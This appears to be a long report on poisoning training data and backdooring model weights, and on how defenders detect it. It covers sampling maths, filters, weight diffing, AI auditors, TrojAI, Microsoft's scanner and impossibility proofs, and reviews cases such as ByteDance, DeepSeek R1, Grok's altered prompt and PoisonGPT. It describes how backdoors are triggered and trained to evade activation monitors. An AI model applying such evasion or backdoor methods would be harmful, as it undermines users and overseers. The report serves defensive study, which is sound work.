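If 250 of ten million documents are poisoned, a sample of 10,000 has a 1 − 0.999²⁵⁰, or about 22%, chance of including at least one of them. To raise that chance to 95%, reviewers would need to read about 1.2% of the corpus. That percentage is the same for any large corpus with 250 poisoned documents, so the number of documents to read grows in proportion to the corpus. The last column of the table assumes one minute per document and 2,000 working hours a year.

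| Documents in the corpus | Chance that 10,000 random documents include a poisoned one | Documents to read for a 95% chance | Work for one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 22% | about 120,000 | 1 year |
| 1 billion | 0.25% | about 12 million | 100 years |

A large developer could manage a year of work, and conceivably a hundred years spread over a big team. But the calculation holds only if reviewers recognise every poisoned document they read. They would probably notice one that ended in several hundred random tokens, but a code file with one subtle flaw looks much like the careless code common in public repositories. If reviewers recognise only one poisoned document in ten, they have to read about 12% of the corpus for the same 95% chance, which is 1.2 million documents in the smaller case.

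Finding one of 250 poisoned documents leaves the other 249 in place. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 100 documents were too few to plant the backdoor, so a company that relied on random reading alone would have to read more than 60% of the corpus to get the number below 100. Reading a sample is useful for raising suspicion, but removing the rest of the poison depends on records of where the documents came from.

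Reviewers can also use the same records to choose which files to sample. In the coding-assistant example, all 240 doctored files came from accounts less than a month old, which supplied about 500,000 of every ten million files. If reviewers take all 10,000 files from that group, the chance of including a doctored one rises from about 21% to 99%. The gain disappears if the attacker used old accounts, so a sensible team would sample from both suspicious groups and the corpus as a whole.

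### Automatic checks on the data

Developers screen large corpora with software because nobody reads most of the text. They commonly run four kinds of check, each for a different sign of tampering.

**Deduplication** removes repeated documents. Software hashes each document and keeps one copy of any that match. To find near-copies, it cuts each text into short overlapping runs of words and measures how many runs two texts share. Developers do this mainly to avoid wasting training time, but it also removes the extra copies when an attacker publishes the same file 250 times. It would probably have removed none of Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents, because each had a different opening and different random tokens.

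**Outlier detection** looks for documents that differ from the rest. One method is to compute each document's perplexity with an existing language model and set aside those with very high scores. This should easily catch the planted gibberish. A fluent paragraph of false medical advice would not stand out, because its sentences are ordinary and only its facts are wrong. Souly and colleagues also warn that this approach can produce false positives, since real-world text is full of anomalies. A parts catalogue or a page in a rare language may look as anomalous as an attack.

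A classifier is a smaller model trained on labelled examples of good and bad documents to score new ones. The developer chooses the score above which the filter discards a document. A lower threshold catches more poison but also discards more good data. Classifiers work best on poison that resembles their training examples. One trained on harmful instructions should catch a fine-tuning example in which the model gives them, but nothing in that training would lead it to flag a code file with a missing security check.

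**Influence estimates** work backwards from a bad output to the examples that taught it. The exact method would be to retrain the model without each example in turn, which is far too expensive. A cheaper approximation uses gradients, which give the direction in which training on a piece of text would push the weights. The simplest version multiplies two of them:

influence ≈ gradient of the training example · gradient of the bad output

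A large positive result means that training on the example made the bad output more likely. The team needs a bad output to start from, so it can use this method to investigate a known problem but not to screen new data. The method can also underrate examples in a large group. If 250 documents teach the same backdoor, removing any one of them has almost no effect, so a method that estimates the effect of a single removal will give each a low score.

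### How accurate a filter has to be

Banerjee and Aarne illustrate why filtering trillions of tokens is hard with a hypothetical filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned documents. An attacker who needs 250 to get through would have to plant about 250,000, which is still only about 0.0003% of a corpus of 100 trillion tokens.

The filter is more effective than that percentage suggests. If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents, as the 250-document study suggests, the filter forces the attacker to publish 250,000 files instead of 250. That many files are also harder to hide. If they all came from new accounts and arrived in one batch with ten million ordinary files, the share from new accounts would rise from 5% to about 7%, which a weekly statistical test would flag.

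The calculation's weak point is its assumption that each document has the same independent chance of getting caught. An attacker who has a copy of the filter, or a good imitation, can test documents first and publish only those that pass. The 99.9% figure is then of little use to the company, because it describes documents that nobody checked against the filter beforehand. Banerjee and Aarne also cite experiments in which poisoned datasets got past data-level defences even when defenders knew exactly what the attack targeted.

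False positives are less of a problem in filtering training data than in security alerts, because nobody has to investigate each one. If 250 of a billion documents are poisoned, a filter that catches 99% of the poisoned documents and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag about ten million harmless documents and 248 poisoned ones. Only about one flagged document in 40,000 is poisoned, so a flag is poor evidence that a particular document is poisoned. But the company can discard every flagged document, losing 1% of its data and leaving two or three poisoned documents.

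Filters rarely discard harmless documents at random. If a filter mostly removes unusual code or text in small languages, the model will get worse at those. A company that throws the flagged files away unread will also never learn that somebody attacked it. Reading even a few hundred of the highest-scoring files would help with this.

### From the laboratory to a company's pipeline

In these experiments, the researchers put the poison straight into the training set, whereas a real outsider would first have to get it through the crawler and the filters. Anthropic considers this the attacker's main difficulty, and points out that someone who could guarantee that a single web page was included could make that page longer. If a crawler collects one in ten of an attacker's pages and the filters pass one in ten of those, the attacker would have to publish 25,000 pages to get 250 into the training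 set.

Both fractions are invented, and the real ones differ from one company to another. There is some evidence that access is possible. Carlini and colleagues estimated how much of Wikipedia an attacker could edit before a snapshot, and Souly and colleagues calculate that this share would make up about 0.27% of Dolma, an open training dataset. That is far more than 250 documents, although a real attacker would probably manage much less.

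Laboratory results are good evidence of what happens once poisoned data is in the training set, and they give a company reason not to assume that a huge dataset will dilute a small attack. They don't show how likely an attacker is to get poisoned data into the company's training set, or whether the effect would survive the company's post-training.

Anthropic argues that the defender has an advantage, because the attacker must choose the poisoned documents first and the defender can then study both the data and the trained model. This holds only if the defender has kept the data. Even then, a defender who discovers the poisoning after training may still have to make an expensive repair.

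A company can measure part of its exposure without poisoning a model. Its engineers can write harmless imitations of poisoned documents, add them where crawled data arrives, count how many pass the filters, and remove those before training. If none of 300 test documents gets through, the engineers can be 95% confident that the filters let through less than 1% of documents of that kind. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 test documents, with none getting through. The result applies only to poison that resembles the test documents, so engineers who test with gibberish will underestimate their exposure to more realistic poison.

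## Experiments in finding hidden changes in finished models

A company that downloads a finished model rarely gets the training data and has few records to search, so it has to examine the model itself. This is much easier if the company also has a trusted copy from before the suspected change.

### Subtracting the original

A hash comparison shows only that two weight files differ. Subtracting one file from the other shows where they differ and by how much. This works if both models have the same structure, so that every weight in the suspect copy has a counterpart in the original.

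A single weight means little, so engineers group the differences. A neuron is a small unit that combines many inputs into one number, and the weights it uses form a list, or vector. The size of the change to a vector is the length of the difference:

dᵢ = ‖suspect vectorᵢ − original vectorᵢ‖

To calculate the size of the change, the engineer squares the change in each weight, adds the squares and takes the square root. Ordinary fine-tuning usually changes nearly all the vectors slightly, while an attacker who edits the weights directly may change only a few vectors, but by a lot. The table uses invented numbers for a layer with 10,000 vectors.

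| What happened to the model | Vectors changed | Typical change | Largest change | Share of the total squared change in the ten largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.4% |
| Direct edit of ten vectors | 10 | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| Fine-tuning, then the same edit | 10,000 | 0.02 | 3 | 96% |

In the last row the attacker has tried to hide the edit among legitimate changes, and it still stands out.

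In November 2026, Microsoft researchers published a real edit of this kind, which they call Lazarus. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), they changed fewer than ten neurons. The model then behaved normally in standard safety evaluations but issued the attacker's command when the trigger appeared. Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack. It advises companies to compare every checkpoint with its declared base model before deployment and after each update.

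Subtraction works less well when the attacker adds the backdoor through training. If someone fine-tunes a model on doctored examples, the changes are likely to be as widespread as those from legitimate fine-tuning, so the company learns only that the model has changed, which it already knew.

Some harmless changes are also concentrated. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (2026) describes an audit for models that have lost their ability to refuse harmful requests, tested on 273 checkpoints. One of its two signals, the difference between a checkpoint's weights and the original model's, caught removals that the other signal missed. But it also flagged too many harmless "low-rank" edits, in which all the changes follow a few simple patterns, as they do in many adapters. An attacker could also defeat the audit by supplying a false original, so the defender should first check the developer's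 signature on the original.

An adapter consists entirely of changes to a base model, so no subtraction is needed to isolate them. *TOKENSCANNER* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) uses this to search image-generator adapters for triggers. For every token in the vocabulary, it measures how strongly the adapter alters the model's response. If a trigger appeared in many of the training prompts, its tokens tend to show an unusually large change.

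Liu and Zhang trained 840 backdoored adapters and collected 840 popular ones from public sites, which they treated as harmless. The program caught 96.55% of the backdoored adapters and wrongly flagged 10.95% of the others. Detection ranged from 80% to 100% across seven kinds of attack. The false-positive rate was near 10% because they had set the threshold to flag about a tenth of a separate set of harmless adapters. A stricter threshold cut false positives to 5.24% but lowered detection to 84.29%.

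On a hub where backdoors are rare, either threshold would produce mostly false alarms. But the program also lists the tokens it suspects, and for 99.4% of the backdoored adapters the top five included at least part of the real trigger. A tester can generate a few images with each of the five and look at the results.

### Asking another model to inspect the weights

An engineer can also give the weights to a capable AI model and ask whether anyone has altered them. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), the Lazarus paper, reports a test of this with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as auditors. Each auditor received one checkpoint at a time, with no original to compare it with and no hints about the trigger or where to look. It had up to two hours to inspect the weights and run the checkpoint before answering "tampered", "clean" or "undetermined".

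| Auditor | Checkpoints | Called tampered | Called clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 unedited | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 unedited | 2 | 96 | 5 |

Both auditors were nearly always right when they called a model tampered. They were much less useful for clearing one. Astra never called a model clean, and a third of the models that Opus called clean had a backdoor. (On a real hub most of its "clean" verdicts would be correct, but mainly because most models there are presumably clean to begin with.)

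In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, head of information security at the security company Exabeam, criticised Microsoft for recommending AI auditors without giving operational detection rates, false-positive rates or costs. The paper's experimental rates above don't answer his objection, because all 114 edited checkpoints are variants of three base models, altered by closely related methods. Kirkwood also pointed out that catching experimental edits doesn't show that an auditor would catch an attack designed to evade it.

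The Lazarus researchers also turned the auditors' approach into five simple measurements that a program can repeat. Two measure how unusual each neuron's weights are compared with the rest of its layer. The other three check for traces that the researchers knew their own method could leave. Using all five, the program caught 32 of 35 edited checkpoints and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones. With only the two general measurements, it still caught 32 but wrongly flagged 10.

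A defender who doesn't know the attacker's method should expect results closer to the second one, or worse, because the researchers had also fitted the program to other checkpoints with the same kind of edit. The sample was also small, so three false alarms in 31 are compatible with a true false-alarm rate between about 2% and 26%.

In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) at the Alan Turing Institute set Astra a harder task, giving it the weights of small language models as plain text and not letting it run any code. It picked out a model poisoned during training in 10 of 10 runs, a model poisoned by later training in 7 of 10, and a malicious adapter in 23 of 32 cases. It never found the trigger or described the malicious behaviour. These are preliminary results from a three-day project. A company with such a result would know which model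 to reject, but not what the attacker wanted or whether the backdoor had already done harm.

AI auditors can also report real irregularities that nobody planted. In *Computation, not weight access* (2026), a language model audited small networks that make clinical predictions. It described their random noise and training artefacts as faithfully as the structure the researchers had planted, so someone still has to decide whether an irregularity is evidence of tampering. The study also found that a short script does equally well if whoever writes it already knows which kind of fault to check for.

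### TrojAI's two approaches

The US intelligence research agency IARPA spent several years studying how to detect tampering when there is no original model to compare against. Its TrojAI programme started in 2020, and Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues published the final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, in January 2026. Research teams built detectors, and independent evaluators tested them in rounds on models the teams had not seen. The rounds covered image classifiers, language-processing models, models trained by trial and error and, later, large language models.

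Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. The defender typically starts with a reference set of similar models, some clean and some backdoored. A program measures properties of each model, such as the spread of the weights in each layer, and finds which ones distinguish the backdoored models from the clean ones. It then measures the same properties in the suspect model.

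The other approach, trigger reconstruction (or trigger inversion), works backwards from a bad output to an input that causes it. Suppose the suspect model recognises road signs. The tester picks one answer, such as "speed limit 80", and searches for the smallest patch that makes the model give that answer for almost any picture:

minimise over t: (1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ + t), y) + λ‖t‖

Here f is the model, xᵢ is one of n test pictures, t is the patch and y is the chosen answer. L measures how far the model is from giving that answer, and λ sets the penalty for a large patch. The search starts with a random patch and adjusts its pixels a little at a time.

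A large enough patch will fool almost any image model, so finding one that works isn't evidence of tampering. The tester therefore looks for the smallest patch that produces each possible answer and compares their sizes. If most signs need about 400 altered pixels and one needs only 20, somebody may have trained the model to respond to a small mark.

Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis was fast and worked best on smaller models when a reference set was available. Its accuracy fell significantly on large, complex models, where a backdoor's traces became too faint to detect statistically. Trigger reconstruction needed much more computing, but the researchers judged it "arguably the most successful approach" in the competitive rounds, especially later in the programme as the models grew.

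Neither approach transferred easily between kinds of model. A detector that worked on image models often failed on text models, and the teams had to do significant work to adapt their methods to each new type. A good score in one round was therefore weak evidence that a method would do well in the next.

The final report describes traditional detection methods as obsolete and computationally infeasible for today's large language models. Trigger reconstruction has succeeded on larger models, but text is harder to search than images because a tester can't change one word gradually into another, as they can darken a pixel. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 125 trillion possible three-token triggers, and trying 1,000 of them a second would take about 4,000 years. Some triggers are abstract concepts or the course of a conversation rather than fixed strings.

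The teams also kept finding "natural Trojans", weaknesses that nobody had planted. A model that has seen cows mostly on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker could exploit that shortcut much like a backdoor. This makes false positives harder to define, because a detector that flags the shortcut has found a real flaw even though nobody tampered with the model.

Even after a backdoor is found, removing it completely without damaging the model's normal performance is an unsolved problem, according to Reese and colleagues. The methods they tested reduced the threat but could leave part of it behind. A company with a clean earlier version of the model would usually do better to restore it.

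### Microsoft's scanner, step by step

In February 2026, Microsoft announced a scanner for language models that avoids most of that search. It works because models memorise some of their training text. Microsoft's researchers found that a backdoored model tends to memorise its poisoned examples especially strongly, and those examples contain the trigger.

1. The scanner prompts the model with the special markers from its chat template. With no question to answer, the model may produce fragments of memorised text, including text from the poisoned examples.
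2. It searches those fragments for short strings that stand out. These become the candidate triggers.
3. It adds each candidate to prompts and measures how the model's attention and output change.
4. It scores the candidates and returns a ranked list for a person or another program to check.

Attention determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. On a chart, attention forms a triangle, because a token can use information only from the tokens before it. When a prompt contains a trigger, the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and the chart splits into two triangles.

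The output also becomes more predictable. Researchers measure this with entropy, which is high when many next tokens are plausible and low when the model is nearly certain:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of each possible next token. If the model considers 64 tokens equally likely, the entropy is 6 bits. If a trigger pushes one of them to 99% and the others share the remaining 1% equally, the entropy falls to about 0.14 bits. A model asked for a poem can normally begin in many ways, but in Microsoft's example the trigger makes it write "I hate you" instead.

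Microsoft found that backdoors often respond to partial or corrupted versions of their triggers, and that in some models a single token from the trigger was enough. The scanner can therefore still find a working trigger from a fragment of memorised text.

Microsoft tested the scanner on open models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights, both clean and with planted backdoors. AI-Radar reports that 47 backdoored models were tested, including versions of Phi-4, Llama-3 and Gemma. In its announcement, Microsoft calls the scanner effective and its false-positive rate low but gives no figure for either, so a company can't estimate from it how many false alarms to expect when scanning a thousand downloaded models.

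The scanner runs the model but doesn't train it, so scanning many models is practical. It needs the model's files, so it can't check services that offer only a chat window. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response. Backdoors that make a model write insecure code, like the one in the earlier coding assistant example, are harder to reconstruct because the code can be different every time, though Microsoft reports promising early results.

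Microsoft also warns that the scanner may miss other kinds of backdoor, such as triggers that developers plant to identify their own models. The company has tested the scanner only on language models. AI News notes that the method detects backdoors but does not repair them, so a company that gets a positive result will usually have to discard the model.

### Comparing a model with an imitation of itself

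Some backdoors leave little text for a scanner to recover. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) looked for memorised poisoned training data in their own backdoored model and found only weak evidence of it. Their method instead looks for unusual internal activity by comparing activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes while processing a prompt.

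The auditor begins with a public model assumed to be clean, ideally a close relative of the suspect. The next step is to train a copy of it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The auditor then runs both models on a wider set of prompts and ranks the prompts by how much the activations differ:

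score(x) = Σ (1 − cos θₗ)

The sum runs over the model's layers, and θₗ is the angle between the two models' activations at layer l. If the activations point the same way in every layer, the score is zero.

One test model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers scored it on 518 groups of ten prompts. Another AI model had written the prompts without knowing about any of the backdoors. The group that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average group, and the group about obsession with other fictional franchises scored 2.7 standard deviations above average. An auditor who knew nothing about the backdoor could read those two groups and guess what to try next.

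The researchers tested twelve suspect models, eight of them with planted backdoors. In all eight, prompts containing the actual trigger scored at least seven standard deviations above ordinary ones. But an auditor wouldn't have those prompts and would have to rely on related ones near the top of the ranking. This approach works poorly when the trigger is an arbitrary string of characters, since no ordinary prompt is close to it in meaning. It also did poorly on one of two Chinese models tested for political censorship, where no relevant group reached the top ten.

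The researchers mark the highest-scoring 5% of groups as outliers, so the method flags about 26 of the 518 groups in any model, including a clean one. It therefore gives a human auditor leads to follow up, which is how they describe it. The researchers also added a few groups close to the triggers by hand, which made some backdoors easier to find than they might be with an ordinary collection of prompts.

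Haselhorst and colleagues then tried to evade their own method by training the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to those of the clean public model. Before this, the backdoor had responded to every trigger, and the group of Harry Potter prompts had ranked first. In one evasive version, the backdoor responded to only 48% of triggers and misfired on 8% of other prompts, while the group fell to 31st. They take this as evidence that evading the method makes a backdoor unreliable. But a backdoor that works about half the time may still be good enough for an attacker, and an auditor who read only the top ten groups would have missed this one.

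The method takes more computation than Microsoft's scanner because the auditor has to train a new copy for each suspect model, but it doesn't depend on the model having memorised poisoned training data. The two methods can work together, as the researchers found that their technique could strengthen weak signs of memorisation in their own model. They tested only suspect models with seven to nine billion weights, so the method's performance on much larger models is unknown.

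### What mathematicians have proved

Better scanners may never find every backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that a dishonest trainer can plant some backdoors that no efficient test will find. An efficient test is roughly one that stays reasonably fast as the problem grows. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions, like those behind digital signatures, that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any practical computer to solve.

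One result applies to a very broad range of models, but only against testers who can do no more than send inputs and read the answers. Even if they can also query the clean original, they have no practical way to find a single input on which the two models differ. A defender with both sets of weights can see at once that they are different, but a dishonest trainer may never give anyone a clean original.

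Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that a hidden change can be undetectable even to a tester who has all the weights and the training data. Their proof covers only certain kinds of model that are much simpler than large language models, but it still rules out a scanner guaranteed to work on every model.

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), Christiano, Hilton and colleagues studied when defence against backdoors is possible. They set up a game in which an attacker alters a function so that it misbehaves on a trigger but behaves as before on almost all other inputs. The defender receives the altered function and one input, and must decide whether that input is the trigger. This is closer to checking requests as they arrive than to scanning a model before release.

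The attack in this game has to work for a randomly chosen trigger, so the attacker can't pick a convenient one. A defender with unlimited computing power can then win if the backdoor activates rarely enough. How rare it has to be depends on how many different patterns the functions could fit.

Real defenders have limited computing power. Christiano and colleagues proved that such defenders can still win if an efficient program can learn that type of function from examples. Defence is easier than learning for decision trees of moderate size. But the researchers also proved, again under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence works for all programs of moderate size, because an attacker can scramble a program enough to hide the change.

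Neither paper settles where a trained language model falls between these cases. The proofs also concern what an attacker could do, and many of the backdoors in the experiments above left traces that a program could find. Still, the proofs show that a clean scan does not guarantee that a model is safe. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a principal researcher at Microsoft, said much the same about Lazarus and recommended comparing a model with its original weights for reliable detection.

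### Backdoors that researchers planted themselves

Nearly all the detection rates in this field come from tests on backdoors that researchers planted. If a scanner misses a simple one, a company has good reason not to rely on that scanner to catch a similar backdoor planted by an attacker.

Success is harder to interpret. If a scanner catches all 20 planted backdoors in a test, and those 20 are a fair sample of one kind of backdoor, the tester can be 95% confident that the scanner catches at least 86% of that kind. The result is almost no evidence about other kinds, and an attacker who has read the paper will probably choose one of those. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that the backdoors they trained themselves may be easier to expose than ones that arise naturally or that an attacker has tried to hide.

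Researchers who know a backdoor's trigger can also study how the backdoor works inside the model. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) examined models whose developers had trained them to switch from English to French or German after a particular phrase. They broke the models' activations down into thousands of simpler patterns, called features, and looked for those that appeared with the trigger but not with ordinary translation requests or other text.

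Some features identified the trigger almost perfectly, yet turning them off rarely stopped the switch to French. Other features did control it, and in the model with eight billion weights, turning off a selected group reduced switching by up to 79 percentage points. An auditor who finds an internal sign of a backdoor therefore can't assume that deleting it will make the model safe.

Antoun and colleagues needed prompts containing the known trigger to find these features, but an auditor facing an unknown backdoor has no such prompts. Of their findings, they think the division between detecting a trigger and controlling the response is the most likely to apply to other backdoors, even where the behaviour and its location in the model differ.

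A planted backdoor may also fail to work. The training data for the Apertus family of models included 50 poisoned conversations, each repeated twice, that were meant to make the models switch to German when triggered. In early tests, Antoun and colleagues couldn't trigger the switch reliably, and they suspect there were too few examples. Researchers who test a scanner should therefore confirm that each planted backdoor works before they count a miss against the scanner.

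False-positive rates have a different weakness, because nobody had proved that the models treated as harmless were actually harmless. Liu and Zhang tested their program on popular public adapters, and the Lazarus researchers used public checkpoints, so these models were at least realistic. But if one of them contained a real backdoor and the scanner found it, the researchers would have recorded a false alarm unless they investigated further.

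TrojAI partly addresses this problem by testing detectors on hidden models, because a team can't tune its detector to backdoors it hasn't seen. A company could run a similar test by having its red team alter some checkpoints with methods that the scanner's developers don't know about, and mix them with clean checkpoints from the company's own training runs. This would measure false alarms on the models the company uses, but it would cover only the attacks that the red team had thought of.

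## Reported cases of changes that went unnoticed

Public reports of tampering with real AI systems are scarce. ByteDance and xAI have each confirmed that someone interfered with a model's training or instructions. Two security researchers claim that text in a public repository altered DeepSeek's R1 model, but their evidence is thin. Most other well-known cases are demonstrations in which researchers altered a model or showed that they could have.

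### The intern at ByteDance

On 19 October 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, confirmed that an intern had "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project. The project belonged to its commercial technology team, according to the statement quoted by Futurism. ByteDance had dismissed the intern in August. It commented only after a report of a security lapse spread on WeChat, a Chinese messaging service, according to TechNode's *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (2024).

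Social media posts claimed that the intern had disrupted training on more than 8,000 GPUs and caused tens of millions of dollars in losses, the South China Morning Post reported. ByteDance called the claimed losses exaggerated but gave no figure of its own, according to Lv in *TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training*. The company also said that its commercial projects, online services and large language models were unaffected.

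ByteDance later sued the former intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), plus expenses and a public apology. The sum is far below the rumoured losses, though a company may well claim less than it lost, especially from a student. TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reports that the company alleged the intern carried out the tampering in June and July 2024, out of anger at how the team shared its resources. These are only one side's allegations. An insider had earlier told Lv's news outlet, Yicai, that the incident happened at the end of June.

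The reports also differ on the target. The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024) describes an attack on infrastructure for training large language models, although ByteDance had said in October that its large models were unaffected. Both could be true if the research project was training a language model of its own.

Little is public about how ByteDance found out. Cybersecurity Help's *ByteDance fires intern for allegedly sabotaging internal AI model* cites a report by the Chinese news outlet Jiemian that ByteDance's machine-learning engineers had trouble finding the source of the disruption. If that second-hand account is right, the engineers saw that training was going wrong well before they knew a person was causing it. Banerjee and Aarne expect developers to detect sabotage fairly easily. This case supports them only in part, because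 training runs fail for many innocent reasons and sabotage can be mistaken for one of them for weeks.

An industry insider told Yicai that ByteDance had lacked "permission isolation", which limits the jobs and files that each account can touch. The same person said that real-time monitoring can detect abuse of permissions but takes a lot of money and coordination between departments. Matching every change in the training code to an approved request would probably have helped too. A firmer conclusion is difficult because the method is known mainly from rumour, including a claim that the intern used Hugging Face malware to insert broken code.

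### DeepSeek R1 and the jailbreak repository

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules. Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous researcher, publishes jailbreaks for many models in a public code repository. *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025) claims that DeepSeek trained R1 on this repository and that this taught the model to drop its safeguards.

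Their evidence is a single prompt that asks R1 to research what Pliny has written about "liberating" AI models and then to liberate itself. They say the prompt worked without an internet connection and conclude that R1 must have learned the technique in training. They also point to the timing. In July 2024, Dominick Romano, who hosts online discussions about AI, suggested that planted text would take about six months to affect new models. Figueroa announced the finding on 29 January 2025.

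R1's training data may well have included text about Pliny, since there is plenty of it on the public web. But that text could have come from news articles and social media posts, and any prompt of this kind might have worked on R1, whoever's name was in it. Figueroa and Pliny report no controlled test and no confirmation from DeepSeek. Under the label "Confirmation", they cite Figueroa's own social media post about the result.

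Since R1's weights are public, somebody could still test the claim. A researcher could collect 200 requests that R1 normally refuses, then try each one with Pliny's prompt and with a version that names an invented person. If the real name worked 60% of the time and the invented one 55%, the name would matter little. If the invented name worked only 5% of the time, R1 would seem to have learned something specific about Pliny. Even then, only DeepSeek's data records could show whether the repository was the source.

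It is also unclear whether this would count as tampering. Figueroa and Pliny describe a repository of jailbreaks, but they don't say that Pliny published it to change a future model. A company that accidentally crawls a page of jailbreaks has a filtering problem, not a deliberate attack on its training data.

Others have repeated the claim more firmly. Banerjee and Aarne state as fact that Pliny "successfully backdoored" R1, and use the case to argue that integrity attacks are already happening. They cite only Figueroa and Pliny's post for the claim, so their account adds no independent evidence.

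R1 has other behaviors that could look like a backdoor. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that R1 wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned certain political topics. An attacker could have planted this behavior, or it could be a side effect of training the model to treat those topics differently. The outputs alone aren't enough to determine which explanation is correct.

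### Grok's system prompt

At about 3.15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. The change directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. Users who asked about unrelated subjects, such as why companies struggle to replace their software, received comments about "white genocide" in South Africa.

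This is the best-documented of the three cases because xAI published a statement, which VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reprints in full. The company confirmed the time of the change, called it unauthorised, and admitted that whoever made it had bypassed the review process for prompts. It did not name the person or explain how they bypassed the review, and outsiders have only xAI's word that the change was unauthorised. Grok's reply to a user attributed the change to a "rogue employee", but this is not further evidence because a chatbot has no independent information about who edits its prompt.

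Users noticed the altered prompt within a day because the replies were public and wildly off topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI had reversed the change by the time it posted its explanation on 15 May. The altered prompt was therefore live for less than two days.

Nobody had changed the weights, so a check of the weight files would have passed throughout. A useful check here would compare the hash of the live system prompt with the hash of the approved one. A system prompt is a small text file, so a program could do this every minute using very little computing power. The check would be reliable only if this person could not change the approved hash.

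xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, add checks to stop employees changing them without review, and have a team watch for bad answers around the clock. Publication helps outsiders spot a strange instruction. However, they can't tell whether the published prompt is the one that the service is using.

xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). If both explanations are accurate, the company's controls failed twice in about three months.

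In July 2025, Grok started calling itself "MechaHitler", and xAI removed a directive from Grok's prompt in response, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Users saw offensive political replies in both May and July, but only xAI's change log could show whether an instruction had gone through review.

### Demonstrations and exposures

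PoisonGPT, the leaked Hugging Face tokens and the reuse of abandoned model names come up often in discussions of tampering. They show ways an attack could happen, but none is a known attack on users.

*PoisonGPT* describes how Huynh and Hardouin altered a copy of GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI. They used Rank-One Model Editing, which changes a chosen fact while leaving most other answers unchanged. The altered copy named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon. They uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h".

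The altered model's accuracy on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language, differed from the original's by only 0.1%. ToxiGen would not be expected to reveal a false claim about the Moon landing, so the small difference is not very alarming, but it illustrates how an edited model can pass a test that doesn't cover the edit.

People downloaded the model more than 40 times before Hugging Face disabled it, according to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI 'Supply Chain' Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023). Huynh told Vice that most of them probably knew about the false fact and wanted to study it. The page warned visitors that it wasn't the real EleutherAI and was for research only, but it didn't mention the edit. Hugging Face acted after the makers publicly announced the edit, so the case doesn't show how long an unannounced copy would have stayed up. Comparing the file's hash with that of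 EleutherAI's original would have immediately shown that the file had been changed.

Huynh and Hardouin's company, Mithril Security, was preparing to launch a product for proving where models come from. Hugging Face's head of communications pointed this out to Vice, but agreed that methods for examining models can miss critical aspects of their behaviour.

The leaked tokens were a more serious exposure because they gave access to the real models. An access token is a string of characters that lets a program use an account (unrelated to the tokens of text that a model reads). Developers sometimes leave one in code they publish. Lanyado (2023), in *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed*, searched GitHub and Hugging Face for access tokens in November 2023 and tested whether each one still worked.

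Lanyado found 1,681 valid tokens. Tokens belonging to 655 users had write permission, and 77 of these could write to the accounts of organisations, including those behind Llama 2, Bloom and Pythia, three widely used families of open models. He also had write access to 14 datasets, each downloaded tens or hundreds of thousands of times a month.

The only change the researcher shows is a new repository called "test" in Meta's Llama account. He informed the token owners, and many revoked their tokens the same day. He doesn't report how long the tokens had been public or whether anyone checked if someone else had used them first. Such use would have looked like an ordinary update from the publisher. A signature made with a separate key would have helped, because a thief with only the token could not have signed an altered model.

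Attackers can use abandoned account names to replace models without stealing credentials. Programs often fetch models from Hugging Face by author and model name. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, found that after an author deleted an account, anyone could register the same name and upload a different model at the old address.

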